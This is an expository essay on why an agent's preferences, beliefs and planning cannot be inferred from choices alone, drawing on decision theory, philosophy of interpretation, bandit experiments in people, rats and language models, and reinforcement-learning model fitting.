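Skalse and Abate show that an observer may be unable to infer an agent's preferences even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how the agent discounts. Suppose a diner gives tomorrow half the weight of today and turns down a salad for a burger worth 1.5 today. The salad may be worth 1 today, or it may be worth 2 tomorrow because she will feel better then. In either case she counts it as 1 and chooses the burger. A patient adviser would recommend the burger in the first case and the salad in the second, but the observer can't tell from her choices which case is real.

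Their theorems generalise this to noisy agents in tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. They cover exponential and hyperbolic discounting, and planners who look a fixed number of steps ahead and ignore the rest. In nearly every such task, some reward function other than the agent's own fits all the observed behaviour but gives a different prediction of what the agent would do if it put a different weight on the next step. So an observer who knows exactly how short-sighted a diner is may still be unable to work out what she would choose if she planned well.

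### When the experimenter sets the reward

An experimenter can remove the doubt about preference by setting the payoff of each option. Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008) gave people bandit problems and found clear differences in how individuals made their choices. Some of these differences correlated with scores on tests of general intelligence. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, the differences are more likely to reflect planning or expectations than preferences.

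In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on three sizes of Google's Gemma2 language model. They described a room with coloured buttons, told each model to collect as much reward as possible, and let it press 50 times. When there were ten buttons and the models could reason in writing, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after the first ten presses and returned to whichever had given the best rewards so far.

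Fixing the reward doesn't rule out every rival explanation for apparent greed. The researchers also gave the models invented histories in which one button appeared repeatedly, whether or not it paid well. With long repetitions, the smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, which is copying rather than greed. The largest model did so only 14% of the time and tended to choose the best-paying button instead. An observer who saw only ordinary play could easily have mistaken the small model's copying for a strong preference for one button.

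Low expectations are another possible reason for leaving a button alone. To test whether the largest model could work out which button to try, Schmied and colleagues told it to use a standard method that adds a bonus to the average reward of rarely tried buttons. The model identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method. Its main weakness was therefore that it tried too few buttons, since it could use the results well enough once it had them.

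Training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. After training on bandit problems with rewards for good results, the smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons. An extra reward during training for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. But better scores don't always mean more exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compared two ways of training language models on bandit problems and traced much of the improvement to more sophisticated exploitation of what the models already knew.

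Other failures can resemble greed. According to *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), language models explore when instructed to, but have trouble telling apart options with nearly equal rewards. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) used language models to carry out a method that draws a random guess about each option from current beliefs and picks the option with the best guess. The system did better over 100 choices than the ordinary version of the method when the guesses were random enough, but many runs became nearly greedy when they were less random, even though the instructions and starting beliefs were the same.

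All four studies date from 2025, and Schmied and colleagues did not test the strongest models available at the time. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

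## Low priors and other mistaken beliefs

A diner who plans perfectly may still avoid the fish because she expects the cook to be bad. To recognise this, an observer has to separate what she expects from how much she would enjoy good fish. The observer can't do this from a single lunch, because the diner's choice then depends only on the product qv, where q is the probability she assigns to the cook being good and v is the value she places on good fish.

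### Trading belief against utility

Two diners have a usual lunch worth 0.6. The hopeful diner gives the cook a 50% chance of being good and would value good fish at 0.8. The doubtful diner gives the cook only a 20% chance but would value good fish at 2. Both expect 0.4 from one visit, so with one lunch left they both stay with their usual lunch. If the usual lunch got worse, both would switch as soon as it was worth less than 0.4.

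With two lunches left, they behave differently. Each expects to lose 0.2 on average by trying the fish today. The hopeful diner has a 50% chance of finding a good cook and gaining 0.2 tomorrow, an expected gain of 0.1, so she refuses. The doubtful diner has only a 20% chance of finding a good cook, but she would then gain 1.4 tomorrow, an expected gain of 0.28, so she tries the fish.

Longer stays therefore help only an observer who knows how far ahead each diner plans. If the doubtful diner is greedy, she refuses on a two-lunch stay, just as the hopeful diner does. Discounting can also hide the difference. A hopeful diner who weighs all her lunches equally is exactly indifferent on a three-lunch stay and goes only on stays of four lunches or more, as does a doubtful diner who gives each lunch 45% of the weight of the one before.

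### When the same outcome is worth more in some circumstances

Decision theorists know this trade-off in a more general form. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices among bets meet certain conditions acts as if they assign a utility to each outcome and a probability to each state of the world, and maximise expected utility. Only one set of probabilities fits the choices, so the theorem seems to offer a way to infer beliefs from behaviour.

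Karni (2008) objects in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that this uniqueness comes from a convention. Savage's model assumes that an outcome is equally valuable in every state of the world, and no choice among the model's bets could show that this assumption is false.

Suppose someone is indifferent between winning $10 if it rains tomorrow and winning $10 if it stays dry. If $10 is worth the same to her in any weather, she thinks rain has a 50% chance. But if $10 is worth twice as much to her when it rains, perhaps because she needs a taxi, she thinks rain has only a one in three chance.

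Karni gives a general recipe for such alternatives. Choose any positive number γ for each state, divide every utility in that state by γ, and multiply the state's probability by γ. Then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1:

new utility = u/γ, new probability = πγ/E(γ),

where π is the old probability and E(γ) is the average of γ under the old probabilities. Each state's contribution to expected utility changes by the same factor, so every comparison between bets comes out as before. In the rain example, γ is 1/2 for rain and 1 for dry weather.

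Watching her react to a weather forecast may not help tell the two readings apart. If the forecast is twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, the 50% probability of rain rises to 67% and the one-in-three probability rises to 50%. Under both readings, she now values a bet on rain twice as much as a bet on dry weather.

The two-lunch test in the café also relies on Savage's convention. Another diner might believe there is only a 20% chance that the cook is good, but value every lunch in town four times as much if the cook is good. The fish is then worth 3.2 to her if the cook is good and 0 if the cook is bad, while her usual lunch is worth 2.4 and 0.6 respectively. She makes the same choice as the hopeful diner, however long the stay.

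A cook across the street would not normally improve a diner's usual sandwich, so an observer can reasonably dismiss this possibility. Assuming that circumstances don't change an outcome's value is riskier in health insurance, because money may be worth more or less to someone who is ill. Karni warns that an insurer may describe a client's present choices correctly but be wrong about the client's beliefs. When new information arrives, the insurer may then offer a policy that the client accepts but that no longer gives the client a reason to take care.

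Theorists have looked for extra evidence that would restore a unique probability. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler start with a model in which many probabilities fit the same choices, and offer an economic argument for selecting one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* adds preferences over imaginary lotteries whose prizes include the state itself, such as a 30% chance of "rain and $10". Because the odds are stated, these preferences show how much money is worth to the person in each state, and ordinary bets then reveal the person's own odds. But nobody can make it rain with a 30% chance, so the observer would have to ask about these preferences rather than infer them from actual choices.

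Even when behaviour gives no sign that utility depends on the state, the standard method may not find the person's true beliefs. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* finds that, in this case, the standard method and one based on Karni and Schmeidler's axioms can give different probabilities. It argues that the second method's probabilities are the ones that represent the person's beliefs.

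Karni's own solution uses choices that affect the odds. Someone worried about heart disease can diet, exercise and buy insurance. If a policy's compensation makes illness and health equally good for her, a worrying blood test no longer changes how much care she takes. An observer can look for this in her behaviour and use it to fix the scale of utility in each state. The method doesn't work for the diner, who can't make the cook any better.

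### Interpreting a stranger

Philosophers met the problem when they asked how anyone could understand a complete stranger. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who hears someone speak an unknown language. If the speaker utters the same sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining, but only if the speaker believes at those times that it is. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together, and he looked to decision theory for a model of how to do so. David Lewis posed a similar problem, in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a person and has to deduce what that person believes, wants and means.

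Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson escapes the circle by holding one factor steady while studying the other. He does this with the principle of charity, under which the interpreter chooses meanings that make as many of the speaker's accepted sentences true as possible. In Lewis's version, the interpreter attributes beliefs that are rational given the person's evidence.

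The café observer could choose a value for q by interpreting the diner charitably. If most restaurants in town are decent and the diner has heard nothing bad about this one, the charitable assumption is that she thinks the cook is probably good. An observer who assumes this will misread the pessimist's refusal, as before.

*Radical interpretation and decision theory* points out that Lewis's principle requires the interpreter to already know a good deal about the person's mind, including what evidence she has and how strongly she takes it to support each conclusion. People with different beliefs and desires will also disagree about which interpretation is charitable.

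Lewis and Davidson hoped that decision theory would supply a firmer starting point, and they relied on Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which a person ranks possible pieces of news. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* shows that even a complete record of a perfectly consistent person's choices fixes only the products of probability and utility. Suppose Karla would be glad to learn that it will snow in London and her career will succeed, or that it will snow in Copenhagen and her career will succeed. Learning nothing is worth 0 to her. She may give the London news a 30% chance and a value of 1, and the Copenhagen news a 25% chance and a value of 2. Or she may give them chances of 60% and 75%, and values of 0.5 and 0.67. The products are 0.3 and 0.5 either way, and with suitable numbers for all other news, she would make the same choices in both cases. The interpreter therefore can't tell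 which of the two she thinks is more likely.

Stronger theories avoid this ambiguity, but they need more information about the person. Savage's theory requires preferences about impossible acts, such as an act that has the same consequence whether or not a meteorite kills everyone. Another theory adds preferences between conditional statements. A person might prefer learning "if there's chicken, there'll be white wine" to learning "if there's beef, there'll be beer", but no choice of dinner would reveal this preference. A third theory adds facts about which things the person thinks more likely, which the interpreter was trying to discover.

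Proof that the cook is good would be worth 0.2 per lunch to the hopeful diner and 1.4 to the doubtful one. In their case, the remaining ambiguity can't be as harmless as Davidson suggested when he compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Lewis answered that if serious ambiguity remains, we haven't yet found all the principles of interpretation. An observer of real people can use more than consistency, including a rough idea of what people usually like and know.

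An observer who assumes that people's beliefs are true can also attribute to them desires they don't have. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine someone who compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers the clip in which it moves left. An observer who assumes that the person knows how the grid works will infer that there is something valuable at the left edge.

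Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by the rewards it shows plus the person's estimate of what will follow. When two clips end on the same square, that estimate is the same for both and cancels out, so the comparison depends only on how the person values the rewards along the way. They prove that this method recovers the person's goals even when the person's beliefs are false, provided the person judges all the clips by one consistent set of beliefs about the future. The method relies on comparisons between clips, and a record of someone's lunches doesn't contain any.

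McGinn's *Radical interpretation and epistemology* rejects charity altogether. He argues that if interpreting people required their beliefs to be mostly true, nobody could seriously worry about being wrong about the whole external world, yet philosophers do. McGinn would first work out what a person has perceived, and only then attribute beliefs to them. This is useful advice for the café observer, who needs to know what the diner has eaten in the past.

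### Why pessimism lasts

Mistaken beliefs matter more because experience does not always correct them. A diner who expects too much of a new café will go there and find out that she was wrong. If she expects too little, her pessimism is self-confirming, because she stays away and never gets any evidence against it.

Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied learning in organisations, described a version of this as the "hot stove effect". The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Here the pessimism begins with a real bad experience, after which the learner avoids the option and misses the better experiences that would have balanced the bad one.

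Suppose a diner's usual lunch is worth 0.6 and lunch at each of ten new cafés is worth 0.65. She guesses that five of the cafés are worth 0.85 and five are worth 0.45, so her errors average zero at first. She tries the five that look good and corrects her opinion of them, but she never tries the others, so her average error becomes −0.1.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, apply this idea to people who don't yet know their own tastes. One of the three avoided celeriac for years because she thought it was unpleasant, then liked it when she tried it. In their model, a forward-looking consumer deliberately samples new goods but never tries some of them, because each trial uses money she could have spent on something she knows she likes. She is less likely to try a good if she is impatient, poor or risk-averse, or if the good is expensive, rarely available or sold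 only in large quantities.

An online experiment with fictitious goods tested much of the model. Each good had a fixed value for each participant, who saw a starting guess equal to that value plus a random error, which was as likely to be positive as negative. The software revealed the true value once the participant had bought enough of the good. Participants kept their pessimistic errors, as the model predicts, but made more mistakes than it allows for. Since the starting guesses had no overall bias, the lasting pessimism must have come from what people chose to try.

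Steady habits don't necessarily show what a person likes best. Delaney and colleagues note that choices become stable once a person stops trying new things, whether or not she has found her favourite option.

### Learners who stop too soon

Planning ahead reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild studied a seller who doesn't know how much customers will pay. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) explains that he treated this as a bandit problem with prices as the arms. Even with the best possible strategy, the seller may never learn which price is better, because experiments cost money. Economists call this incomplete learning.

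Suppose that, in their simple version of the problem, each new customer will pay at most either 1 or 0.6. At a price of 0.6 everyone buys, so the seller learns nothing. At a price of 1, an unknown share λ of customers buy. The seller initially thinks that λ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and gives revenue from each customer 90% of the weight of revenue from the one before. Always charging 0.6 is then worth 6.

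The seller expects to gain by trying the high price on the first customer. If she keeps it after a sale and drops it after a refusal, her plan is worth 6.2. But a refusal lowers her estimate of λ from a half to a third. Trying the high price again would then be worth only about 5.9, less than charging 0.6, even if she could learn λ exactly from one more customer. She therefore charges 0.6 from then on, and since everyone pays it, she learns nothing more about λ. If λ is really 0.8, there is a 20% chance that the first customer refuses and she then earns 0.6 per customer when she could have averaged 0.8.

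This seller wants as much money as possible and plans as well as anyone could, but someone who began watching at the second customer might think that she was greedy, or that she wanted her customers to have a bargain. With fewer sales ahead, she would experiment even less. By Loginova and Taylor's formula, if the low price were above about 0.56, a seller with the same beliefs and only two customers, whose sales count equally, would charge it to both.

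Learning can be incomplete even when customers behave predictably. In *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) found that whether a learner eventually reaches the highest payoff depends on features such as how smoothly payoffs change across actions. If profit rises steadily to a single peak, a seller can find it by making small changes in price. If a higher peak may exist far away, she has to give up a good price to look for it.

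Caution may also come from the planner rather than from a belief. Malladi (2025), in *Guarantees in Price Experimentation*, works out how a firm should set prices to maximise its guaranteed profit. The firm acts as if demand followed the flattest conceivable line through its last price and quantity. An observer who assumed that the firm was maximising expected profit would probably conclude that it believed this, though it need not.

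*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the most extreme example of lasting pessimism. The paper studies AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could generate, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected future reward. Leike and Hutter show that a suitable prior makes AIXI follow almost any policy, however pointless. This "dogmatic prior" gives a high probability to a world in which departing from the policy brings zero reward forever.

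In this construction, ε sets how strong the fear is. If ε is 0.1, the agent gives the punishing world a probability of about 91% and ordinary worlds the remaining 9%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so disobeying is worth at most 0.09 on average. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. The punishing world looks exactly like the ordinary worlds until the agent disobeys, so nothing the agent sees while obeying changes the 91%.

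Leike and Hutter also prove that if the agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. An observer who knows such an agent's exact rewards and knows that it plans perfectly can therefore still explain anything it does by choosing a suitable prior. These priors are artificial, but the theorem shows that knowing an agent's planner and preferences isn't enough to predict its behaviour without some limit on what it might believe.

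According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), extra exploration can ease the problem. One form is Thompson sampling, which language models carried out in the previous section. Here the agent randomly draws a possible world according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were the real one. An agent 91% sure of the punishment would ignore it in about 9% of its draws, and would soon discover if it was imaginary. If the punishment were real, ignoring it would bring it on.

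### When a low expectation is reasonable

The pessimist in the café example gives the cook a 10% chance. Suppose she once considered every possible share of good fish restaurants equally likely, and has since eaten at eight fish restaurants, all bad. Bayes' rule then gives a 10% chance that the next one is good. The same calculation gives the explorer's 40% after three restaurants, one of them good.

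An observer who meets the pessimist on her first day in town has seen none of those eight meals. If the observer assumes she shares the explorer's 40%, he will read too much into her refusal and tend to underestimate how much she likes fish.

A reasonable belief can still be false in a particular case. Among all the sellers in the pricing example whose first customer refuses, the average λ is a third, as they believe, but the high price would have been better for 16% of them. None of these sellers has reasoned badly, and an adviser with the same information couldn't improve on their decision.

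The diner with ten new cafés did make a mistake. Every café she tried was worth 0.65 when she had guessed 0.85, so she should have concluded that her guesses were unreliable. She could have moved her low guesses closer to 0.65 without visiting any more cafés.

We can also ask whether different experiences would have changed the belief. If the pessimist's eight meals had all been good, she would now give the next cook a 90% chance of making a good meal. An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior would be just as afraid after any history of obedience, so its experience doesn't support the fear.

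## When exploration looks like preference

Most of the diners discussed so far have refused the fish. A diner who does cross the street is just as easy to misread, because an observer may mistake her curiosity about the food for a liking for it.

### A visit that exaggerates a taste

Suppose a diner has ten lunches left and thinks the cook has a 30% chance of being good. She values good fish at 1 and her usual lunch at 0.6. The first visit is worth only 0.3 on average, half the value of her usual lunch. But over all ten lunches, trying the fish is worth 6.78 on average and keeping to her usual lunch is worth 6, so she will try the fish if she plans ahead.

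An observer who knows about the 30% but assumes that she is greedy must explain the visit by today's lunch alone. The fish must then be worth more than 0.6 on average, so the observer concludes that v is above 2, at least twice its real value. An observer who knows that she is planning over ten lunches concludes only that v is above 0.74.

Her later lunches don't correct the mistake, because she would make the same choices if v were 3. She keeps going back if the cook is good and returns to her old café if the cook is bad. The mistake could still lead to bad advice on her last day in town. An adviser who thought that v was 2.5 would send her to another unknown fish restaurant with a 30% chance of being good, when she would rather have her usual lunch.

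If the observer knows v but not q, the same assumption makes her look like an optimist who gives the cook more than a 60% chance.

Some diners really are optimists, and others visit for different reasons. In the table, the optimist gives the cook a 70% chance. The novelty lover gives the cook a 30% chance, like the explorer, but gets an extra 0.4 from eating anywhere for the first time. The absent-minded diner means to go to her usual café but sometimes walks through the wrong door.

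| Diner | Goes with ten lunches left | Goes on her last day | Goes on her last day if the new lunch is certain to be worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | yes | no | no |
| Optimist | yes | yes | no |
| Novelty lover | yes | yes | yes |
| Absent-minded | occasionally | occasionally | occasionally |

Only the explorer goes for the sake of later lunches. She would still go with four lunches left, but not with three.

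### Directed and random exploration

Psychologists divide exploration into two kinds. In directed exploration, a person adds a bonus to an option's value because it is informative. In random exploration, a person's choices become more variable, so she sometimes tries options she would otherwise pass over.

Geana (2015), in *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration*, puts both into one formula. Leaving out any preference for the left or right side, the probability of choosing option a over option b is

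p(a) = 1/(1 + exp[(R_b − R_a + A(I_b − I_a))/σ]).

R is the average reward the person has seen from an option, and A is the information bonus. I_b − I_a is 1 if b is more informative than a, −1 if b is less informative, and 0 if they are equally informative. The decision noise, σ, sets how variable the choices are. Without the bonus, the model is softmax choice with α equal to 1/σ.

Suppose the less familiar option has paid 8 points less on average. With no bonus and a σ of 4, a person chooses it 12% of the time. Doubling σ raises this to 27%, while adding a bonus of 8 points instead raises it to 50%. A larger bonus makes the less familiar option the more likely choice, which noise alone can't do at any value of σ.

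People may also become more random when they know less. Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, found evidence of both kinds of exploration in two experiments, and a model that combined them fitted the choices best. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, which applies this model to 44 of Gershman's participants, gives the probability of choosing the left option as

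Φ(β(Q_L − Q_R)/√(u_L² + u_R²) + γ(u_L − u_R)).

Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value, so it turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. Q is the person's estimate of an option's value, and u is the uncertainty of that estimate. The first term produces random exploration, because a given difference in value affects the choice less when total uncertainty is high. The second produces directed exploration by raising the probability of choosing the more uncertain option.

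In this model, one try cuts the uncertainty about an option from 10 to about 3. Suppose the left option looks 5 points better, β is 1 and γ is 0. A person who has tried both options once chooses the left one 88% of the time. If she has never tried the right one, she chooses the left one only 68% of the time, and raising γ to 0.05 lowers this to 55%.

*Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* compares two other forms of random exploration. Thompson sampling makes choices more random as uncertainty grows, while the ε-greedy rule adds the same amount of randomness regardless of uncertainty. The paper treats a bonus for novelty as a separate strategy, and reports that people combine computationally demanding strategies with simple ones.

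### Why people know the better option better

An observer has trouble telling these strategies apart in everyday choices because people choose better options more often and therefore know more about those options (Wilson, Geana et al., 2014).

Suppose a diner has eaten 16 of her last 20 lunches at the café she likes better. The other café is now less familiar and, as far as she knows, worse. If she goes there tomorrow, she may want to learn more about it or she may have chosen carelessly. If she stays away, she may seem to dislike uncertainty when she is only choosing the food she likes. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* makes the same point about people trying to maximise their immediate reward.

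Geana suggests that this confound may explain why some earlier experiments, including work by Steyvers and colleagues, found evidence of directed exploration in bandit problems while others found none.

### The Horizon task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues designed the Horizon task, an experiment that removes the confound by making people's first choices for them. Geana reports that 31 Princeton students each played 320 games with two slot machines. Each machine paid between 1 and 100 points, with a standard deviation of 8 around its own average. One machine's average was 40 or 60, and the other's differed from it by 4 to 30 points.

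The computer dictated the first four plays of every game. In some games it made the student play each machine twice. In others, the student had to play one machine once and the other three times, so the student knew less about one machine for reasons unrelated to how well it paid. The student then had one or six free choices, and knew from the start how many. The results of earlier plays stayed on the screen.

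Geana analysed only the first free choice, because reward and information become linked again once students choose for themselves. At that first choice, long and short games differ only in how much use the student can make of new information, which doesn't help a student who has no choices left. One more play of the machine seen once reduces the standard error of its average from 8 points to 5.7, while one more play of the machine seen three times reduces it only from 4.6 to 4.

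In the long games, students chose the less familiar machine half the time even when it had paid 8 points less on average. An observer who assumed the students were greedy would infer that they liked that machine enough to give up 8 points for it. The information bonus was larger in long games for 25 of the 30 students in the analysis, and decision noise was larger for 28. Students valued information more than was optimal, and the optimal strategy involves no decision noise.

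*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that comparing long games with short ones controls for how much people like or dislike unknown odds and for how variable their choices usually are. The optimist, the novelty lover and the absent-minded diner would each behave much the same in both kinds of game, so they can't easily explain the increase.

Other research suggests that the two kinds of exploration depend on different processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* found that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected only directed exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found a link between directed exploration and how people discount the future. This makes sense if people explore deliberately to get later rewards.

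These measures may also reflect something lasting about a person. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality and psychiatric assessments* (2025) compared several bandit tasks and found that exploration could be measured across them but was not related to questionnaire scores.

Barkay, Gabay and Hertz (2026), in *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors*, repeated the Horizon task with 35 people while recording their pupil size, which increases with arousal. Participants again favoured the machine they had seen less often. Their odds of choosing the better machine were 18% higher in short games than in long ones, so someone who chose it in 70% of long games would choose it in about 73% of short games.

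Barkay and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of directed exploration than Geana's, because their analysis of choices did not test whether people favoured the less familiar machine more strongly in long games than in short ones. If people favoured it equally in both, a taste for novelty would explain the result just as well.

### Rats and the horizon

In *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, Wang, Gerken and colleagues built a version of the task for rats. Six rats ran around a circular maze with feeders that gave from 0 to 5 drops of sugar water. Each feeder gave the same amount throughout a game. In each game, lights first guided the rat to one feeder three times, so the rat learned how much it gave. The rat then had 1, 6 or 15 free choices between that feeder and another whose amount it did not know.

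Suppose the familiar feeder gives 3 drops per choice and the other gives 2.5 on average. A rat with one choice left should stay with the familiar feeder. With six choices left, staying yields 18 drops, but trying the other feeder first and then using the better of the two yields 20 on average, so a rat that plans ahead should try it.

Wang and colleagues measured directed exploration in rats by estimating the number of drops below which a rat tended to leave the familiar feeder. They also tested people on a similar computer game. Both species explored in a directed way, but when they had more choices left, people explored more and rats explored less.

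An observer who expected rats to respond to the horizon, or length of a game, as people do would misread them. The researchers could show people how long a game would last, but the rats had to learn it from repeated games or from a tone, so their behaviour may reflect what they had learned about the length as well as how they planned.

### Is the noise really exploration?

Random exploration is harder to establish than directed exploration because σ includes every influence on choice that the model leaves out. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, give the example of someone who avoids a restaurant after seeing a former partner go in. The choice looks random to an observer who doesn't know about the former partner.

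To measure how much of the noise has causes of this kind, Wang and Wilson had 65 people play every game of the Horizon task twice. The forced plays and their results were identical both times, and the two copies were several minutes apart so that participants wouldn't notice the repetition. A person who chooses the worse-looking machine 20% of the time purely at random will choose differently in the two copies 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. If what is on the screen fully determines her choice, she will make the same choice both times.

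People were more consistent than pure chance would produce, but far from perfectly so. Wang and Wilson estimate that the results on the screen determined at least 14% of the variability in random exploration, leaving at most 86% as truly random. Some of that 86% may also have a cause that changed between the two copies, such as a passing mood. Both parts grew in proportion in longer games.

Some of the remaining noise may come from errors in learning rather than in choosing. Suppose an exact calculation from a diner's past lunches gives one café an expected value of 0.60 and another 0.58. She makes small errors each time she updates her expectations, and ends up with 0.57 and 0.59. She goes to the second café, which is the greedy choice by her own figures. An observer who does the exact calculation will think she is exploring. Because the error stays in her expectations, she may go to the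 second café for several days, and the observer may then conclude she prefers it.

Some neuroscientists attribute most non-greedy choices to errors like these. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* estimated noise in learning separately from noise in choice. In one of its three conditions, people chose more variably but learned more precisely. A model with a single noise setting could not have captured both changes.

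Learning errors that are equally common in long and short games can't explain why choices are noisier in long games. But Geana's students knew the length of each game before the forced plays began, so they may have followed the payouts less carefully in long games, where they would have time to recover from a mistake. Barkay and colleagues' pupil measurements are consistent with this. When people chose the better machine, their pupils were wider in short games and when the machines were close in value. The researchers take this as a sign that people put in more effort when a choice matters more. So some of what looks like random exploration may be a way of saving effort.

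### Habit and biased learning

Noise makes people's choices more variable, but people also repeat choices more often than their past rewards justify. This may be because they have formed a habit, or because they learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. An observer could mistake either for a strong preference.

Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, examine a model that includes both. After a reward r, a person updates her expectation Q for the option she chose:

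Q ← Q + α₊(r − Q) if r is better than expected,

Q ← Q + α₋(r − Q) if r is worse than expected.

A biased learner has a larger α₊ than α₋. The model also keeps a habit score C for each option. After every choice, the score of the chosen option moves a fraction τ of the way towards 1, and the other's moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. The odds of choosing A over B are then

exp[β(Q_A − Q_B) + φ(C_A − C_B)],

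where β is the weight of expected reward and φ is the weight of habit.

Suppose a diner enjoys half her lunches at each of two cafés, and a lunch is worth 1 if she enjoys it and 0 if she doesn't. She starts by expecting 0.5 from each. If α₊ is 0.3 and α₋ is 0.1, her expectation for the café she visits rises to around 0.75, while her expectation for the one she doesn't visit stays at 0.5. She now has a favourite, though neither café is better. Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, predicted that people with stronger biases would develop favourites in this way.

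A diner who learns without bias can look the same as a biased learner. If τ is 0.2, five visits in a row raise a café's habit score from 0 to 0.67. With φ at 1.5, she then goes back 73% of the time even if she expects the same from both cafés. If an observer told her the two were equally good, she would agree, whereas the biased learner would be surprised.

Researchers disagree about how much of people's repetition comes from habit and how much from a bias towards learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed Palminteri's data in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*. In a model without habit, the bias was significant across 20 participants (p = 0.03). When the model included a habit that builds up gradually, the bias was no longer significant (p = 0.88). Twenty people are too few to rule out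 a small bias, but the estimated bias shrank significantly once the model allowed for habit.

Including both habit and learning bias in the model doesn't fully solve the problem. Vidal-Perez and colleagues fitted a model with habit but no learning bias to data from ten published experiments. They used the fitted settings to simulate people's choices, then analysed those choices with the combined model. The results indicated a learning bias in nearly every experiment, although none of the simulated people had one.

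One reason was that each participant had made few choices. Another was that the standard fitting method has a built-in assumption that habits are probably weak, so it underestimates them and attributes the remaining repetition to biased learning. Removing that assumption reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The error ran mainly in one direction, since the combined model did not detect habits in simulated people who had only a learning bias.

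Faster or more reliable computation would not fix this. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* that the best-fitting settings can be hard to find because the problem is not convex, so a search may stop at settings that fit better than similar ones but not best overall. Their method is faster and performs about as well as existing ones. But when there are few choices to analyse, even the settings that fit best can be wrong.

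Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore propose testing whether the bias in real data is larger than the false bias in data simulated from habit alone. Some of the published biases failed this test, but others passed, as did the combined evidence from all ten experiments. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) also cites a meta-analysis that detected both biased learning and gradual habit. Both processes are probably real, but an observer with a short record of one person's choices can't reliably tell how much each contributes.

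If the habit parameter φ is negative, a person tends to switch away from her recent choices instead of repeating them. Her switching looks like exploration, even if she makes no use of what she learns.

### People who don't yet know what they like

Researchers in these experiments control how many points each option gives, but not what people want from the task. Across five further experiments, Geana found that people were more bored by tasks that taught them too little, and that people who were more bored explored more. In one experiment, people gave up points to escape a boring task. An observer who assumed they wanted only points would count this as a mistake.

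Geana argues that boredom encourages people to look elsewhere when their current activity has little left to teach them. If so, a dislike of monotony can make people explore, as an information bonus would. The novelty lover in the table may enjoy new places partly because this enjoyment leads people to useful discoveries, even if she isn't trying to make any.

People may also explore to learn about themselves. Suppose a diner has never eaten fish but knows that the cook is good. She thinks there is a 30% chance that she will love it, which would make each lunch worth 1, and a 70% chance that she won't be able to eat it. The calculation is the same as at the start of this section, so with ten lunches left she tries it. But an observer can't infer from this choice how much she likes fish, because she doesn't know yet herself.

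She would learn little about her own taste from a good review of the restaurant. The observer might predict her taste better than she can, for example by knowing that most people who share her other tastes love fish. An adviser then has to decide whether to base the advice on the 0.3 she expects from the visit or on what she is likely to discover.

Delaney and colleagues' experiment gave each imaginary good a fixed value for participants to discover. Real tastes can change with experience, so there may be no fixed value to find. Suppose a diner's usual lunch is always worth 0.6 to her, while fish is worth 0.5 the first time she eats it and 0.05 more each time after that until it reaches 0.8. Ten fish lunches are then worth 6.95, compared with 6 for ten of her usual lunches, even though she would enjoy the fish less than her usual lunch on the first day.

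No single value of v describes this diner, because her taste for fish depends on how often she has eaten it. An observer will conclude that she doesn't much like the fish if she tries it once and goes back to her old café, but that she does if she eats it for two weeks. Either conclusion could be correct when the observer reaches it.

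## What behaviour alone cannot determine

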